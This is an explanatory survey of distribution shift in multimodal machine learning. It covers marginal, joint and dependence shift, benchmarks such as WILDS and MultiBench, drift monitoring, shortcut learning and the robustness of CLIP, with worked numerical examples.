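# Distribution shift in multimodal machine learning: marginal shift, joint shift and how to benchmark them

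## Distribution shift and multimodal models

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. A model trained to find tumours on tissue slides from a few hospitals may do worse on slides from another hospital, where the laboratory stains tissue differently. Multimodal machine learning builds models that take several kinds of input, such as the video, sound and transcript of a person speaking. Each kind of input, with its own sensor or format, is called a modality. Researchers have studied distribution shift for decades, mostly in models with a single modality. With several modalities, more can change. A new camera may change the picture but not the sound, both may change, or the relationship between them may differ from the one in the training data.

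### Training and test distributions

In the usual formal setting, each example consists of an input $X$ and a label $Y$ that the model should predict. Training examples come from a distribution $P(X,Y)$, which assigns a probability to every combination of input and label. Test examples come from a distribution $Q(X,Y)$. Ordinary machine learning assumes that $P$ and $Q$ are the same, and distribution shift means they differ.

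If they may differ in any way at all, learning is hopeless. The open textbook section Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* has a short demonstration. Suppose the pictures stay exactly as they were, but from tomorrow every cat counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. Unlabelled test pictures would look just like the training pictures, so no algorithm could detect the change, let alone correct for it. Researchers therefore assume that one part of the distribution moves while another holds still. A joint distribution splits into parts in two ways,

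$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y),$$

and the three standard kinds of shift follow from these factors.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes from $P(X)$ to $Q(X)$, while the rule from input to label, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs may be given cartoons of them, which have the same labels. In label shift, the labels become more or less common, while the inputs that go with each label keep their distribution. For example, a disease may spread through a population without any change in its symptoms. In concept shift, the meaning of the label changes. The textbook's example is the American names for soft drinks, which vary by region. In the notation of *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021), concept shift is the reverse of covariate shift,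 because $P(X)$ stays the same and $P(Y \mid X)$ becomes $Q(Y \mid X)$.

These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Under covariate shift, one can weight each training example by $Q(x)/P(x)$, which gives more weight to inputs that are more common at test time than in training. The exact ratio is unknown, but a second classifier trained to distinguish training inputs from test inputs can estimate it without test labels. Under label shift, the weight is $Q(y)/P(y)$. To estimate it, one measures how often the model predicts each class for examples of each true class on held-out training data, then combines these rates with the mix of its predictions on the test data in a system of linear equations and solves for the true mix of test labels. Concept shift has no comparable remedy, and unless the change is gradual, someone has to collect new labels.

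The weighting method also requires that every input that can occur at test time had some chance of occurring in training, a condition that real data often violate. Dive into Deep Learning describes a real case in which a startup was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The startup had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students as the healthy comparison. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, without any information about the disease. Weighting could not have fixed this, because the data included almost no healthy older men to weight.

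### Encoders and fusion

The input to a multimodal model has one part for each modality, $X = (X_1, \dots, X_k)$. For example, CMU-MOSEI, a widely used dataset for recognising sentiment and emotion, has 22,777 samples with language, video and audio. Because a string of words, a stack of images and a sound wave are so different, most models begin with a separate encoder for each modality. An encoder is a neural network that turns the raw input into a list of numbers, called a representation, for later stages to use.

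Fusion is the step that combines the modalities. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MULTIBENCH++*, distinguish two classical forms. Early fusion concatenates raw or lightly processed inputs and passes them to one model. Late fusion trains a model for each modality and combines their outputs, for instance by averaging the predicted probabilities. Some researchers also use "late fusion" for a single classifier that receives the concatenated outputs of separate encoders. The dominant approach today lies between the two and uses attention, the mechanism behind the Transformer architecture. With attention, the network computes how much weight to give each piece of the input for each example. In one design that Xue and colleagues test, a small Transformer encodes each modality separately, and a deeper one processes the summaries together.

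How a model fuses modalities determines what it can learn about the relation between them. Suppose sarcasm is marked by a mismatch, either cheerful words in a flat voice or gloomy words in a bright one. A model that adds a score for the words to a score for the voice cannot detect this pattern, because neither score depends on the other modality. A model that processes words and voice together can detect it, but then relies on a relation that may change after deployment, even if words and voices, each taken alone, look as they did before (a dependence shift).

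The three textbook categories of distribution shift treat the input $X$ as one block, so "covariate shift" covers a new microphone, a new microphone together with a new camera, and a new relation between sound and picture. An engineer who knows only that $P(X)$ has changed does not know which encoder to retrain, or whether the encoders are the problem.

### Empirical risk minimisation

The ordinary way to train any of these models is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. One pools all the training examples $(x_1,y_1), \dots, (x_n,y_n)$ and adjusts the model $f$ until its average loss is as small as possible:

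$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big).$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how bad a prediction is. The average loss over the training set stands in for the quantity of interest, the expected loss over the whole population. This substitution is reasonable if training and test data come from the same population, but the formula does not include $Q$.

ERM has two weaknesses under shift. First, it will use any regularity that lowers the average loss, including one that holds only in the training data. The textbook describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine, in which every roadside had the same simple texture. The detector learned the texture, so it did very well on further images from the engine but failed badly in a real car. Second, an average gives small groups little weight. If 90 per cent of the examples come from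 one group and 10 per cent from another, a model with 95 per cent accuracy on the first and 50 per cent on the second still reaches 90.5 per cent overall.

### Unseen domains and badly served groups

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications, provides a standard vocabulary for shifts of this kind. It calls each source of data, such as a hospital, a camera or a user, a domain. Each domain $d$ has its own distribution $P_d$. The training data are a mixture of domains, $\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d$, where $q_d^{\text{train}}$ is the proportion from domain $d$. The test data are a mixture with different proportions, $q_d^{\text{test}}$. There are two settings, depending on whether the test domains appeared in training.

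In domain generalisation, the test data come from domains that were absent from training. Koh and colleagues' medical example uses small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. The model has to decide whether a patch contains tumour, and the test patches come from a hospital that contributed no training data. The score is average accuracy across all test patches. A model trained with ERM reached 93.2 per cent on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3 per cent on the new hospital, where accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between training runs. Some of the gap could also reflect one hospital's slides being harder than another's for any model, which Koh and colleagues discuss at length.

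In subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in training, but in different proportions, and the aim is to perform well on each group. The example here is a filter for toxic comments on news sites. The groups are comments that mention a particular identity, such as Christian, Muslim, Black or female, and some of them make up a small part of the training data. Average accuracy can hide a failure on a small group, so the benchmark uses worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any group. Koh and colleagues also split each group into toxic and harmless comments, so that a filter that flags every comment mentioning an identity scores poorly. The ERM model had an average accuracy of 92.2 per cent but a worst-group accuracy of 56.0 per cent, where random guessing would get about 50 per cent.

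The two settings can occur together. In another WILDS dataset, the task is to identify land use in satellite images. The test images come from later years than the training images (new domains), and a score measures performance in the region of the world where the model does worst (known domains in unequal numbers).

WILDS covers photographs, microscope images, molecules, online comments and program code. Each dataset gives the model only one kind of input, so researchers can use WILDS to test how an image model performs on images from a new hospital, but not how a model that combines the image with the patient's notes performs there.

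### MultiBench and its three proposed tests

The question of multimodal shift also arose from *MultiBench* (2021), a multimodal benchmark without distribution shift. Paul Pu Liang and colleagues, a group centred on Carnegie Mellon University, released it to give a scattered field a common way to compare results. It combines 15 datasets, 10 modalities and 20 prediction tasks from six research areas, including healthcare, robotics and affective computing (the recognition of emotion and sentiment).

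In an appendix, Liang's group wrote that nobody had yet explored distribution shift for multimodal data. They described the problem as more complex than with one modality, because a shift can affect the marginal distribution of each modality as well as the joint distribution of all of them. They proposed three tests: affect recognition on different users, object manipulation by different robots, and diagnosis for patients of different age groups.

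*MultiBench* already included datasets from all three areas, and these illustrate the proposal. Its affective datasets combine language, video and audio. A new user has a different face, voice and choice of words, and may also smile when annoyed. The robotics datasets combine camera images with force readings and proprioception (measurements of the robot's joint positions), and all of these may differ on another robot. The healthcare data consists of 36,212 hospital records, with measurements over time and a table of fixed facts about each patient. A normal heart rate for a child is not normal for an adult, so the same reading can call for different conclusions.

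Of the three tests, those on a new robot and a new user measure domain generalisation. The test on age groups does too if the training data contain no patients over 80 and the test data consist of them. If these patients are present but rare in the training data, the test measures subpopulation shift, and worst-group accuracy is the proper score. The short proposal did not specify which case applies, or how to separate a shift in one modality from a shift in the joint distribution.

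The benchmark's measurements were narrower, covering accuracy, computing cost, and robustness to noisy and missing modalities. *MultiZoo & MultiBench* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2023), a later description of the software, lists flipped and cropped images, natural misspellings in text, and abbreviations in spoken audio as examples of the noise. Other tests removed a whole modality or a stretch of time from a recording. These changes are a kind of distribution shift, since a test set full of misspellings has a different distribution of text from a clean training set, but they are artificial, and the experimenter chooses their form and strength. Koh and colleagues point to earlier findings that image models' robustness to artificial corruption need not carry over to real changes between datasets. A model that tolerates typing errors may still make errors on text written in another dialect.

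In MultiBench's list of aims, "generalization" refers to how well one method performs across many datasets from different fields, with each dataset supplying both the training and the test examples. It does not involve training on one group of users and testing on another.

In 2021 the group planned to evaluate shift in later versions, but there is no sign that the three tests were ever released. In 2023 Liang and colleagues still listed performance, complexity and robustness to noisy or missing data, but no tests across users, robots or age groups. The benchmark expanded in other directions, and the chapter on it in Liang's thesis, *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has sections on question answering, retrieval and reinforcement learning. The project page of the CMU MultiComp Lab lists the original three aims and no tests of shift. In November 2025 a different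 group, Xue and colleagues, published a much larger successor with 37 datasets. They adopted MultiBench's evaluation "with only minor adjustments", so they also score models on each dataset's own test portion. Evidence on how well multimodal models work with new users, new robots and patients of other ages therefore has to come from work outside MultiBench.

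## How joint shift differs from shift in each modality

A shift in one modality can be seen in that modality's data alone. If a hospital buys a new scanner, an engineer can find the change by comparing the new images with the old ones. A change in how the images relate to the doctors' notes may not be visible in the images alone or in the notes alone.

### Definitions

Take two modalities, a voice $A$ and a face $V$, with training distribution $p(a,v)$ and test distribution $q(a,v)$. Adding up $p(a,v)$ over all faces gives the marginal distribution of the voice, $p(a)$, and adding up over all voices gives $p(v)$. The joint distribution then splits into three factors:

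$$p(a,v) = p(a)\,p(v)\,r(a,v).$$

The ratio $r(a,v)$ compares how often a voice and a face occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Stuart and Wolf (2026), in *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, use this ratio to study models that learn from matched pairs, such as images and captions. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a pair, and the mean of that logarithm is the mutual information,

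$$I(A;V) = \sum_{a,v} p(a,v)\,\log_2 r(a,v),$$

which is measured in bits and equals zero exactly when the modalities are independent.

A marginal shift in the voice means $q(a) \neq p(a)$. In a simultaneous shift, $q(v) \neq p(v)$ as well. In a pure dependence shift, both marginals stay the same and only $r$ changes. In all three cases $q(a,v) \neq p(a,v)$, so all are joint shifts. Usage of the term varies. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reserves "joint shift" for cases where images and text both change, and the relation between them may also change. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) uses the term for a change in features and labels together.

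It is harder to tell whether dependence has changed when the marginals change too. For every face $v$, the average of $r(a,v)$ over voices has to equal 1, so new marginals usually force a new $r$ even if the relation has not changed in any meaningful way. We therefore need a convention for "the same dependence", and there are at least two. Under the first, which comes from factorizable shift, the dependence is unchanged if $q(a,v) = g(a)\,h(v)\,p(a,v)$, with one reweighting factor per modality. Under the second, it is unchanged if the copula, the function that joins the marginal distributions into a joint one, stays the same. Yang and Ma (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multimodal Machine Learning*, assume that training and test data share a copula, so that only the marginals can shift. Reweighting suits a change in who or what gets sampled. The copula suits a change of instrument, because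 turning up the gain on a microphone rescales every recording without changing the copula. The two conventions can give different answers. For example, doubling the scale of one of two correlated Gaussian measurements preserves their copula, but the shift does not factorize.

A third convention is to hold both conditional distributions, $p(a \mid v)$ and $p(v \mid a)$, fixed, as Oh and colleagues do in the simpler of their two error bounds. Since $p(a \mid v)/p(v \mid a) = p(a)/p(v)$, the two conditionals together determine the marginals if every combination of $a$ and $v$ has positive probability. In that case, neither the marginals nor the joint distribution can shift.

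### The voice and the face

Suppose that the voice $A$ and the face are each pleased half the time and annoyed the other half. The label $Y$ is the speaker's real mood, which the voice always matches, so $Y = A$. In the training data, the face agrees with the voice 90 per cent of the time. In the test data, it agrees only half the time, because the speakers smile out of politeness and frown in concentration.

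| Voice | Face | Training | Test | $r$ in training | $r$ in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pleased | pleased | 45% | 25% | 1.8 | 1 |
| pleased | annoyed | 5% | 25% | 0.2 | 1 |
| annoyed | pleased | 5% | 25% | 0.2 | 1 |
| annoyed | annoyed | 45% | 25% | 1.8 | 1 |

In both datasets, half the voices and half the faces are pleased, and the labels are balanced. The rule $P(Y \mid A,V)$ is also the same, because the mood follows the voice regardless of the face. Only the relation between voice and face differs. Their mutual information is $0.9 \log_2 1.8 + 0.1 \log_2 0.2 \approx 0.53$ bits in training and zero in testing.

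A model that predicts from the voice scores 100 per cent on both datasets, while one that predicts from the face drops from 90 per cent in training to 50 per cent in testing, which is chance level.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. *A Hierarchical Decomposition of Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Cook, 2025) proves that the divergence of a joint distribution from an independent reference is the sum of the divergences of the marginals plus the total correlation, which measures dependence and, for two variables, is the mutual information. Here the test distribution is an independent reference and the marginal terms are zero, so dependence accounts for the full 0.53 bits. The formula requires an independent reference, which real test data rarely provide.

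Mutual information is also a poor alarm for dependence shift, as two more test sets show.

| Data | Pleased faces | Pleased voices | Agreement | Mutual information | Face reader | Voice reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50% | 50% | 90% | 0.53 bits | 90% | 100% |
| Unrelated faces | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Reversed faces | 50% | 50% | 10% | 0.53 bits | 10% | 100% |
| Happier crowd | 90% | 82% | 90% | 0.21 bits | 90% | 100% |

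When the faces are reversed, the mutual information is the same as in training, but the face reader is wrong nine times in ten. In the happier crowd, a given kind of face comes with each kind of voice as often as before, but there are many more pleased faces. Both marginals move a long way and the mutual information drops by more than half, yet the face reader is as accurate as it was in training. A large simultaneous shift can therefore do much less harm than a dependence shift that is invisible in either modality alone.

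### Covariate shift for the whole, concept shift for a part

In standard terminology, the change from training to unrelated faces is covariate shift, because only the distribution of the input $(A,V)$ changes. For a predictor that uses only the face, it is concept shift. The distribution of faces stays the same, but the probability that a person with a pleased face is actually pleased falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

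This affects whether reweighting the training data helps. If the weights are computed from both modalities, each case of disagreement gets a weight of $0.25/0.05 = 5$ and each case of agreement gets about 0.56. The weighted evaluation then correctly estimates the face reader's accuracy at 50 per cent, without test labels. If the weights are computed from the face alone, they all equal 1 and the estimate is still 90 per cent.

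*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) proves the general statement. Suppose training and test data are related by covariate shift for a set of inputs, and some of those inputs are dropped. The remaining inputs keep the covariate-shift property for every possible test distribution if and only if they are sufficient, meaning that they predict the label as well as the full set does on the training distribution. The theorem assumes that anything with zero probability in training also has zero probability in the test data. The voice is sufficient; the face is not, though insufficient inputs can still keep the property under a particular shift, as the face does in the happier crowd. If label shift holds for all the modalities together, it also holds for each one, whether or not that modality is sufficient.

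The same thing happens with real data when nobody recorded the missing part. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a prediction model trained on people in West Virginia and applied in Maryland. When the analysts left education out of the inputs, the relation between the remaining inputs and the label differed between the states, because it averaged over a different mix of education levels in each state.

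*Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) discusses the diagnosis of heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Age and body mass index affect both the recording and the risk of disease. If the mix of patients changes, $P(\text{disease} \mid \text{recording})$ changes, while $P(\text{disease} \mid \text{recording, age})$ can stay the same. In one simulation, a binary patient characteristic reversed the relation between signal and disease, and 40 per cent of the training patients had it. A predictor that used only the signal did worse than chance once more than 80 per cent of the test patients had the characteristic, while one that used both the signal and the characteristic matched the best attainable result throughout. Whether the extra input helps depends on how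 the data arise. Where the characteristic was associated with the disease only through a common cause, including it could make the predictor less robust than leaving it out.

### Three modalities can change without any pair changing

Checking each pair of modalities as well as each single one covers every possible shift when there are only two modalities. With three, the joint distribution can shift even if the distribution of every pair stays the same.

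Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ each be 0 or 1. In training, $A$ and $B$ are independent fair coin flips and $C = A \text{ xor } B$, which means that $C$ is 1 exactly when $A$ and $B$ differ. In testing, $C$ is a third independent fair coin flip. Each variable is balanced in both datasets, and the four combinations of any two variables each have probability 1/4. This holds in training because $C$ also depends on $B$, so it is still a coin flip given $A$ alone, and the same goes for the other pairs. In training, any two of the variables determine the third, but in testing the third is independent of the other two, so the total correlation falls from one bit to zero.

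The sarcasm example from the previous section has this form. Here $A$ is whether the words are cheerful, $B$ is whether the voice is cheerful, and $C$ is whether the speaker raises an eyebrow. The label is sarcasm, defined as a clash between words and voice, and speakers in the training videos raise an eyebrow exactly when the two clash. If the test speakers raise their eyebrows at random, the accuracy of a model that relies on the eyebrow drops from 100 to 50 per cent, but checking every pair of modalities would not detect the shift.

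*Contrasting with Symile* (Saporta, Puli and colleagues, 2024) used the same construction to expose a weakness in CLIP, a popular method that trains encoders to give matched images and captions similar representations. Developers often extend CLIP to more modalities by summing its loss over all pairs. Saporta and colleagues trained such a model on the parity data and tested it on predicting $B$ from $A$ and $C$. It scored 50 per cent, although $A$ and $C$ fully determine $B$. Stuart and Wolf later proved that the sum-of-pairs design can match the conditional distribution of any modality given one other, but cannot represent every joint distribution of three or more. A model that cannot learn a three-way relation cannot use it to predict, so it is not harmed when the relation disappears.

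Parity is an extreme case, as Saporta and colleagues acknowledge, and most real data mix pairwise and higher-order relations. In a milder mixture, one of Cook's small examples, someone draws three tokens without replacement from a bag with two tokens of each of three colours. The total correlation among the draws is 0.248 bits, of which the pairs contribute 0.189 and the three-way term 0.059.

### Monitoring each modality separately

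Companies that run a model in production commonly monitor its inputs for drift with a separate statistical test for each variable. These tests cannot detect pure dependence shift, in which the relationship between variables changes but each variable's marginal distribution stays the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the textbook example of two Gaussian variables whose correlation changes while their means and variances stay fixed. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) gives another example, in which points form a symmetric cross and swapping the labels of its two diagonals leaves every marginal unchanged.

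In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) ran a range of tests on 20 synthetic data streams from five families, built so that the features keep their distribution while their relation to the label changes. One-variable tests caught none of the changes in four families, and succeeded in the fifth only because of a quirk in the program that generated it. Tests that compare whole joint distributions, including the label, caught every change in all five.

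Those joint tests needed labels because the relation that had changed involved them. A change in the relation between voice and face would be visible in unlabelled recordings, so the multimodal problem is easier in this respect. But joint tests can still miss small changes. Pullu and colleagues also planted changes in a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. When the planted change flipped between 5 and 10 per cent of the labels, the best joint test flagged 80.4 per cent of the affected stretches of data, with false alarms on 3.2 per cent of the others. When it flipped less than 0.6 per cent, no test worked reliably. The proportion of positive labels also changed in this experiment, so even the stronger result may partly reflect that change rather than sensitivity to dependence.

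How much separate monitoring misses in practice depends on which shifts occur. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a comparison of shift detectors on image data, unexpectedly found that many one-variable tests, corrected for multiple testing, did about as well as multivariate ones. Most of the shifts it covered, such as noise and rotation, disturb individual variables, so one-variable tests could detect them. Monitoring the right derived quantity can also turn a dependence shift into a marginal one. In the voice-and-face example, a yes-or-no variable for whether the two agree drops from 90 to 50 per cent "yes", which any simple test would detect, but with a camera and a microphone it is hard to define agreement. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data* proposes tracking how much each input contributes to the model's predictions, which can reveal changed interactions that tests on the raw inputs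 miss.

### The number of combinations

Simultaneous shifts are hard to test exhaustively. If each of $k$ modalities can be in any of $n$ conditions, such as clean, blurred or dark for a camera, there are $n^k$ combinations. Testing one modality at a time, with the others clean, takes only $k(n-1)+1$ runs. For three modalities with ten conditions each, that is 28 runs instead of 1,000.

Published experiments show how the number of test conditions grows when modalities shift together. Oh and colleagues crossed seven image conditions with five text conditions, and in a second set four with seven, to get 63 combinations, 61 of them shifted. Varying one modality at a time would have taken 21. *Bridging Modalities via Progressive Re-alignment for Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation*, a 2025 study of models that adapt while in use, pairs each kind of video corruption with six kinds of audio corruption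 and reports the average over the six. This keeps the results readable, but the average can hide one pairing with disastrous results.

Training data alone cannot determine the right prediction for combinations that are missing from them. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that $P(Y \mid X)$ is mathematically arbitrary for inputs that have zero probability in training. In the eyebrow example, only four of the eight combinations of words, voice and eyebrow occur in training. On those four, "follow the eyebrow" and "compare words with voice" give identical answers, so more data from the same source would not separate them. In the voice-and-face example, the 5 per cent cells do provide evidence that the voice is the one to trust.

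The count $n^k$ is a worst case. If each corruption lowers the score by a fixed number of points regardless of the others, the score for every combination can be predicted from single-modality tests. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether losses add up this way. Many combinations also never occur, because conditions have common causes, such as when nightfall both darkens the picture and quiets the street. Yang and Ma make a similar point about hospitals, where a new disease may change the clinical notes and the laboratory values together, while a change in imaging resolution may affect neither.

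### Estimating dependence

Dependence takes more data to estimate than marginals do. With ten types of voice and ten types of face, each marginal has nine free parameters, 18 in all, and the dependence has 81. A third modality with ten types raises these totals to 27 and 972. The informative combinations also tend to be rare. If voice and face agree in 99 per cent of 1,000 training examples, only about ten examples show how they disagree.

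A global measure of change stops being useful for raw pictures and sounds, which have far more than ten types. *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017) argues that as the number of variables grows, the measured magnitude of drift between any two datasets tends towards its maximum of 1. It recommends looking at single variables and small groups instead. This is sensible for high-dimensional data, but it misses a shift in parity, which is visible only when all the variables involved are examined together.

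A learned model can avoid some of this difficulty. A network trained to tell matched pairs of voice and face from shuffled ones in effect estimates $r$, and CLIP's training works on the same principle. Stuart and Wolf prove that, under mild conditions, CLIP's design can approximate any joint distribution of two modalities. Their theorem is about what the network could represent given unlimited data, so it doesn't establish how many examples are needed to estimate $r$. That number may be modest if the relation between the modalities is simple.

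### The modality that is easiest to learn

Nothing so far explains why a model would use the face. In training, a model can score perfectly using the voice but not using the face, so minimising the average loss ought to favour the voice.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that ordinary training can still produce a model that relies on the less reliable input. Each example in its data has 300 numbers. One always equals the label. Another agrees with the label in 90 per cent of training cases and 10 per cent of test cases, but is ten times as large. The other 298 are noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data and less than 40 per cent on the test data.

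When a linear model can separate the training data, many solutions fit it perfectly. Gradient descent with the usual loss drifts towards the one with the largest margin, which keeps every example as far as possible from the decision boundary for a given size of weights. Because the unreliable number is so large, a small weight on it produces a wide margin for nine examples in ten. The model then memorises the remaining tenth from their noise. This works in training, but new examples have different noise, so test accuracy was only about 30 per cent in the group where the two inputs disagree.

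The experiment used two features of a single input, so applying its result to modalities is an inference. A face that is easy to decode would correspond to the large number, and a voice that needs subtle processing would correspond to the small one. The bias is not inevitable. Puli and colleagues prove that when each input contains fewer numbers than there are examples, a linear classifier with equal margins on all examples relies only on the stable number. The bias also helps when the reliable modality is the easy one to decode.

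*Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (2023) models data in which the reliable feature is noisy and the unreliable one is clean. Suppose the voice is the reliable feature and matches the mood in 80 per cent of cases, the face matches it in 90 per cent, and their errors are independent. When the two conflict, a perfectly trained model would follow the face, because that is the best guess under the training distribution. If the face then became unrelated to mood, the model's accuracy would fall to 50 per cent, while a model that used only the voice would stay at 80. Here $P(Y \mid A,V)$ itself has changed, and the drop comes more from the training data than from the training method. A modified version of CMU-MOSI, a multimodal sentiment dataset, tests for a similar shift by changing which words go with which sentiment. *Disentangling Bias by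 Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention* (2025) evaluates a model on this modified version and acknowledges that the dataset mainly covers this one kind of shift.

### When joint shift is no harder

The voice reader scores 100 per cent in every row of the table above. If a model relies only on inputs with a stable relation to the label, changes in the other modalities do not affect it, whether they occur jointly or separately. For such a model, joint shift reduces to marginal shift in the inputs it uses.

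Even a model with the wrong inputs may stay accurate after a shift. In another simulation by Blaas and colleagues, the disease affected the signal much more strongly than the patient's characteristic affected the disease. When the mix of patients changed drastically, every predictor stayed close to the best attainable accuracy, including those that ignored the characteristic, because knowing it had added almost nothing before the shift. A dependence shift can also improve accuracy. If the test faces agreed with the voices 99 per cent of the time, the face reader's accuracy would rise to 99 per cent.

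In *Beyond Invariance*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) build a method on distinctions of this sort. They criticise the common practice of suppressing everything that varies between settings. Their method suppresses varying information only when it contributes little to the prediction. It keeps information that remains reliable and reduces the influence of information that is useful but changes its meaning between settings. To tell these apart, it checks, among other things, how stable each component's effect is across environments, which requires data from more than one environment.

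## Three views on how to deal with multimodal shift

A method like that of Hu and colleagues is worth using only if multimodal shift needs special treatment in training, and not all researchers think it does. One view, which we can call the redundancy view, is that extra modalities already protect a model because one sensor can make up for another. The coverage view is that the variety of the training data matters more than the training method. People who develop special methods and tests usually hold the joint-shift view, that shift across several modalities is a separate problem. The views overlap, and CLIP's record serves as evidence for two of them.

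### Extra modalities as protection

Two modalities carry redundant information when both show the same thing, such as a dog that is visible and barking. They carry complementary information when one shows something the other doesn't. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning*, a 2026 paper that proposes a network module to separate the two kinds, stresses that the mix varies from one example to the next. Redundant information provides a backup, so if fog hides the dog, the barking remains. Complementary information makes a model more accurate, but nothing replaces it when its modality fails.

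A small calculation shows how much a backup is worth. Suppose a camera and a radar both estimate the distance to a pedestrian. Their errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ have mean zero, variance $s^2$ and correlation $c$. The average of the two estimates has error variance

$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right) = \frac{s^2 + s^2 + 2cs^2}{4} = \frac{s^2(1+c)}{2}.$$

If the errors are independent ($c=0$), averaging two sensors halves the variance, so a typical error of 1 metre falls to 0.71 metres. At $c=0.8$ it falls only to 0.95 metres, and at $c=1$ the second sensor adds nothing. Averaging $k$ sensors gives a variance of $s^2(1+(k-1)c)/k$, which never falls below $cs^2$, so no number of sensors with correlation 0.5 is more accurate than two independent ones.

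Averaging therefore protects against shift only when the sensors share a signal but have separate errors. If rain makes only the camera overestimate by 2 metres, the average is off by 1 metre, but if both sensors overestimate by 2 metres, so does the average. A dependence shift may also make the errors correlated while each sensor stays as accurate as before. If the correlation $c$ rises from 0 to 0.9, the error variance of the average rises from $0.5s^2$ to $0.95s^2$. Even then, the average is no worse than a single sensor.

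### CLIP and the value of captions

A second argument for extra modalities concerns training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, which learns from captioned images and can then classify images without any labelled examples ("zero-shot"). It compares an image with a text prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest. Radford's group reported that this classifier did better on shifted test images than supervised classifiers with the same accuracy on ordinary images, including some trained with robustness methods. The advantage shrank when they used labelled images to train a classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder. Averaging across sensors cannot explain the zero-shot advantage, because at test time CLIP receives only one image, and the prompts are the same for every image.

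Yihao Xue and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, offered an explanation in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*. In their model, an image and its caption both come from one list of underlying features $z$, such as the look of a cow and the grass behind it. Each modality $M$ turns the features into pixels or words through a fixed linear map $D_M$ and adds noise:

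$$x_M = D_M\,\mu_M(z) + \xi_M.$$

Here $\mu_M(z)$ is the part of $z$ that appears in the modality, since a caption may leave things out. Training adjusts two linear encoders to make matched images and captions similar and mismatched ones dissimilar. The UCLA group proves that, after training, an image with features $z$ and a text with features $z'$ have a similarity score of roughly $z^\top C z'$, where $C$ holds the average products of image features and caption features in the training data.

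Their first mechanism is intra-class contrasting. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for cows and $-1$ for another animal. The core feature, the animal's look, varies a lot: it has mean $y$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The background feature is close to $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. It matches the label in a proportion $p$ of training images, with $p$ near 1, but is unrelated to the label in the test images. Supervised training prefers the clean background feature and reaches at most two thirds accuracy on the test images, and at most one third where the background is misleading. Contrastive training gives the class $y'$ the score

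$$y'\left[(1+\sigma^2)\,z_{\text{core}} + (2p-1)\,z_{\text{background}}\right].$$

With $\sigma=1$ and $p$ near 1, the animal counts twice as much as the background. A cow on sand is classified correctly whenever its core feature exceeds one half, which happens 69 per cent of the time. Cows on grass are classified correctly 93 per cent of the time, so overall accuracy is 81 per cent. No classifier could exceed 85 per cent. The animal counts for more because the loss also contrasts one cow's photograph with another cow's caption, and the cows' looks, unlike the grass, help to tell them apart.

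The second mechanism, inter-class feature sharing, uses details from other classes. Suppose every training image with the label "tree" has green leaves, while some images with the label "ski resort" show bare trees. A supervised model gets only the label "ski resort", but a caption may mention the bare trees, and this weakens the link between trees and green. In the group's example, the misleading feature is ten times as strong as the core feature, and features from other classes appear at a third of their usual strength. Supervised accuracy is at most 60 per cent. Contrastive training reaches 100 per cent, provided there are enough classes. With $2m$ classes, misleading strength $\alpha$ and background strength $\beta$, the condition is

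$$\beta^2 m > \frac{\alpha^2(1+\beta)}{1-\beta} - 1 + \beta^2.$$

For $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=1/3$, this is nearly 3,600 classes. Web captions may well name that many things, but a dataset with a handful of emotions has far fewer classes.

Both mechanisms depend on detailed captions. Under the theory, captions that are just class labels give no gain in robustness. The group's experiments on two captioned image collections, with six shifted versions of the ImageNet dataset as tests, support this. Robustness fell when the group replaced captions with labels, and also when it stopped contrasting pairs within a class. The contrastive models were more robust in the sense that they lost less accuracy on shifted images than the supervised models did. However, they were less accurate on ordinary images, so they were only about level with the supervised models on the shifted ones. The group expects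 a clearer advantage with more data.

The proofs assume linear encoders, a simplified loss and a core feature that keeps its relation to the label. They also assume prompts that match the average member of a class in the test population, so the prompt for "cow" contains no grass. Most importantly for multimodal shift, they assume that the maps from features to pixels and words stay the same. The theory therefore covers a background that stops predicting the label, but not a new camera or a change in how captions relate to images.

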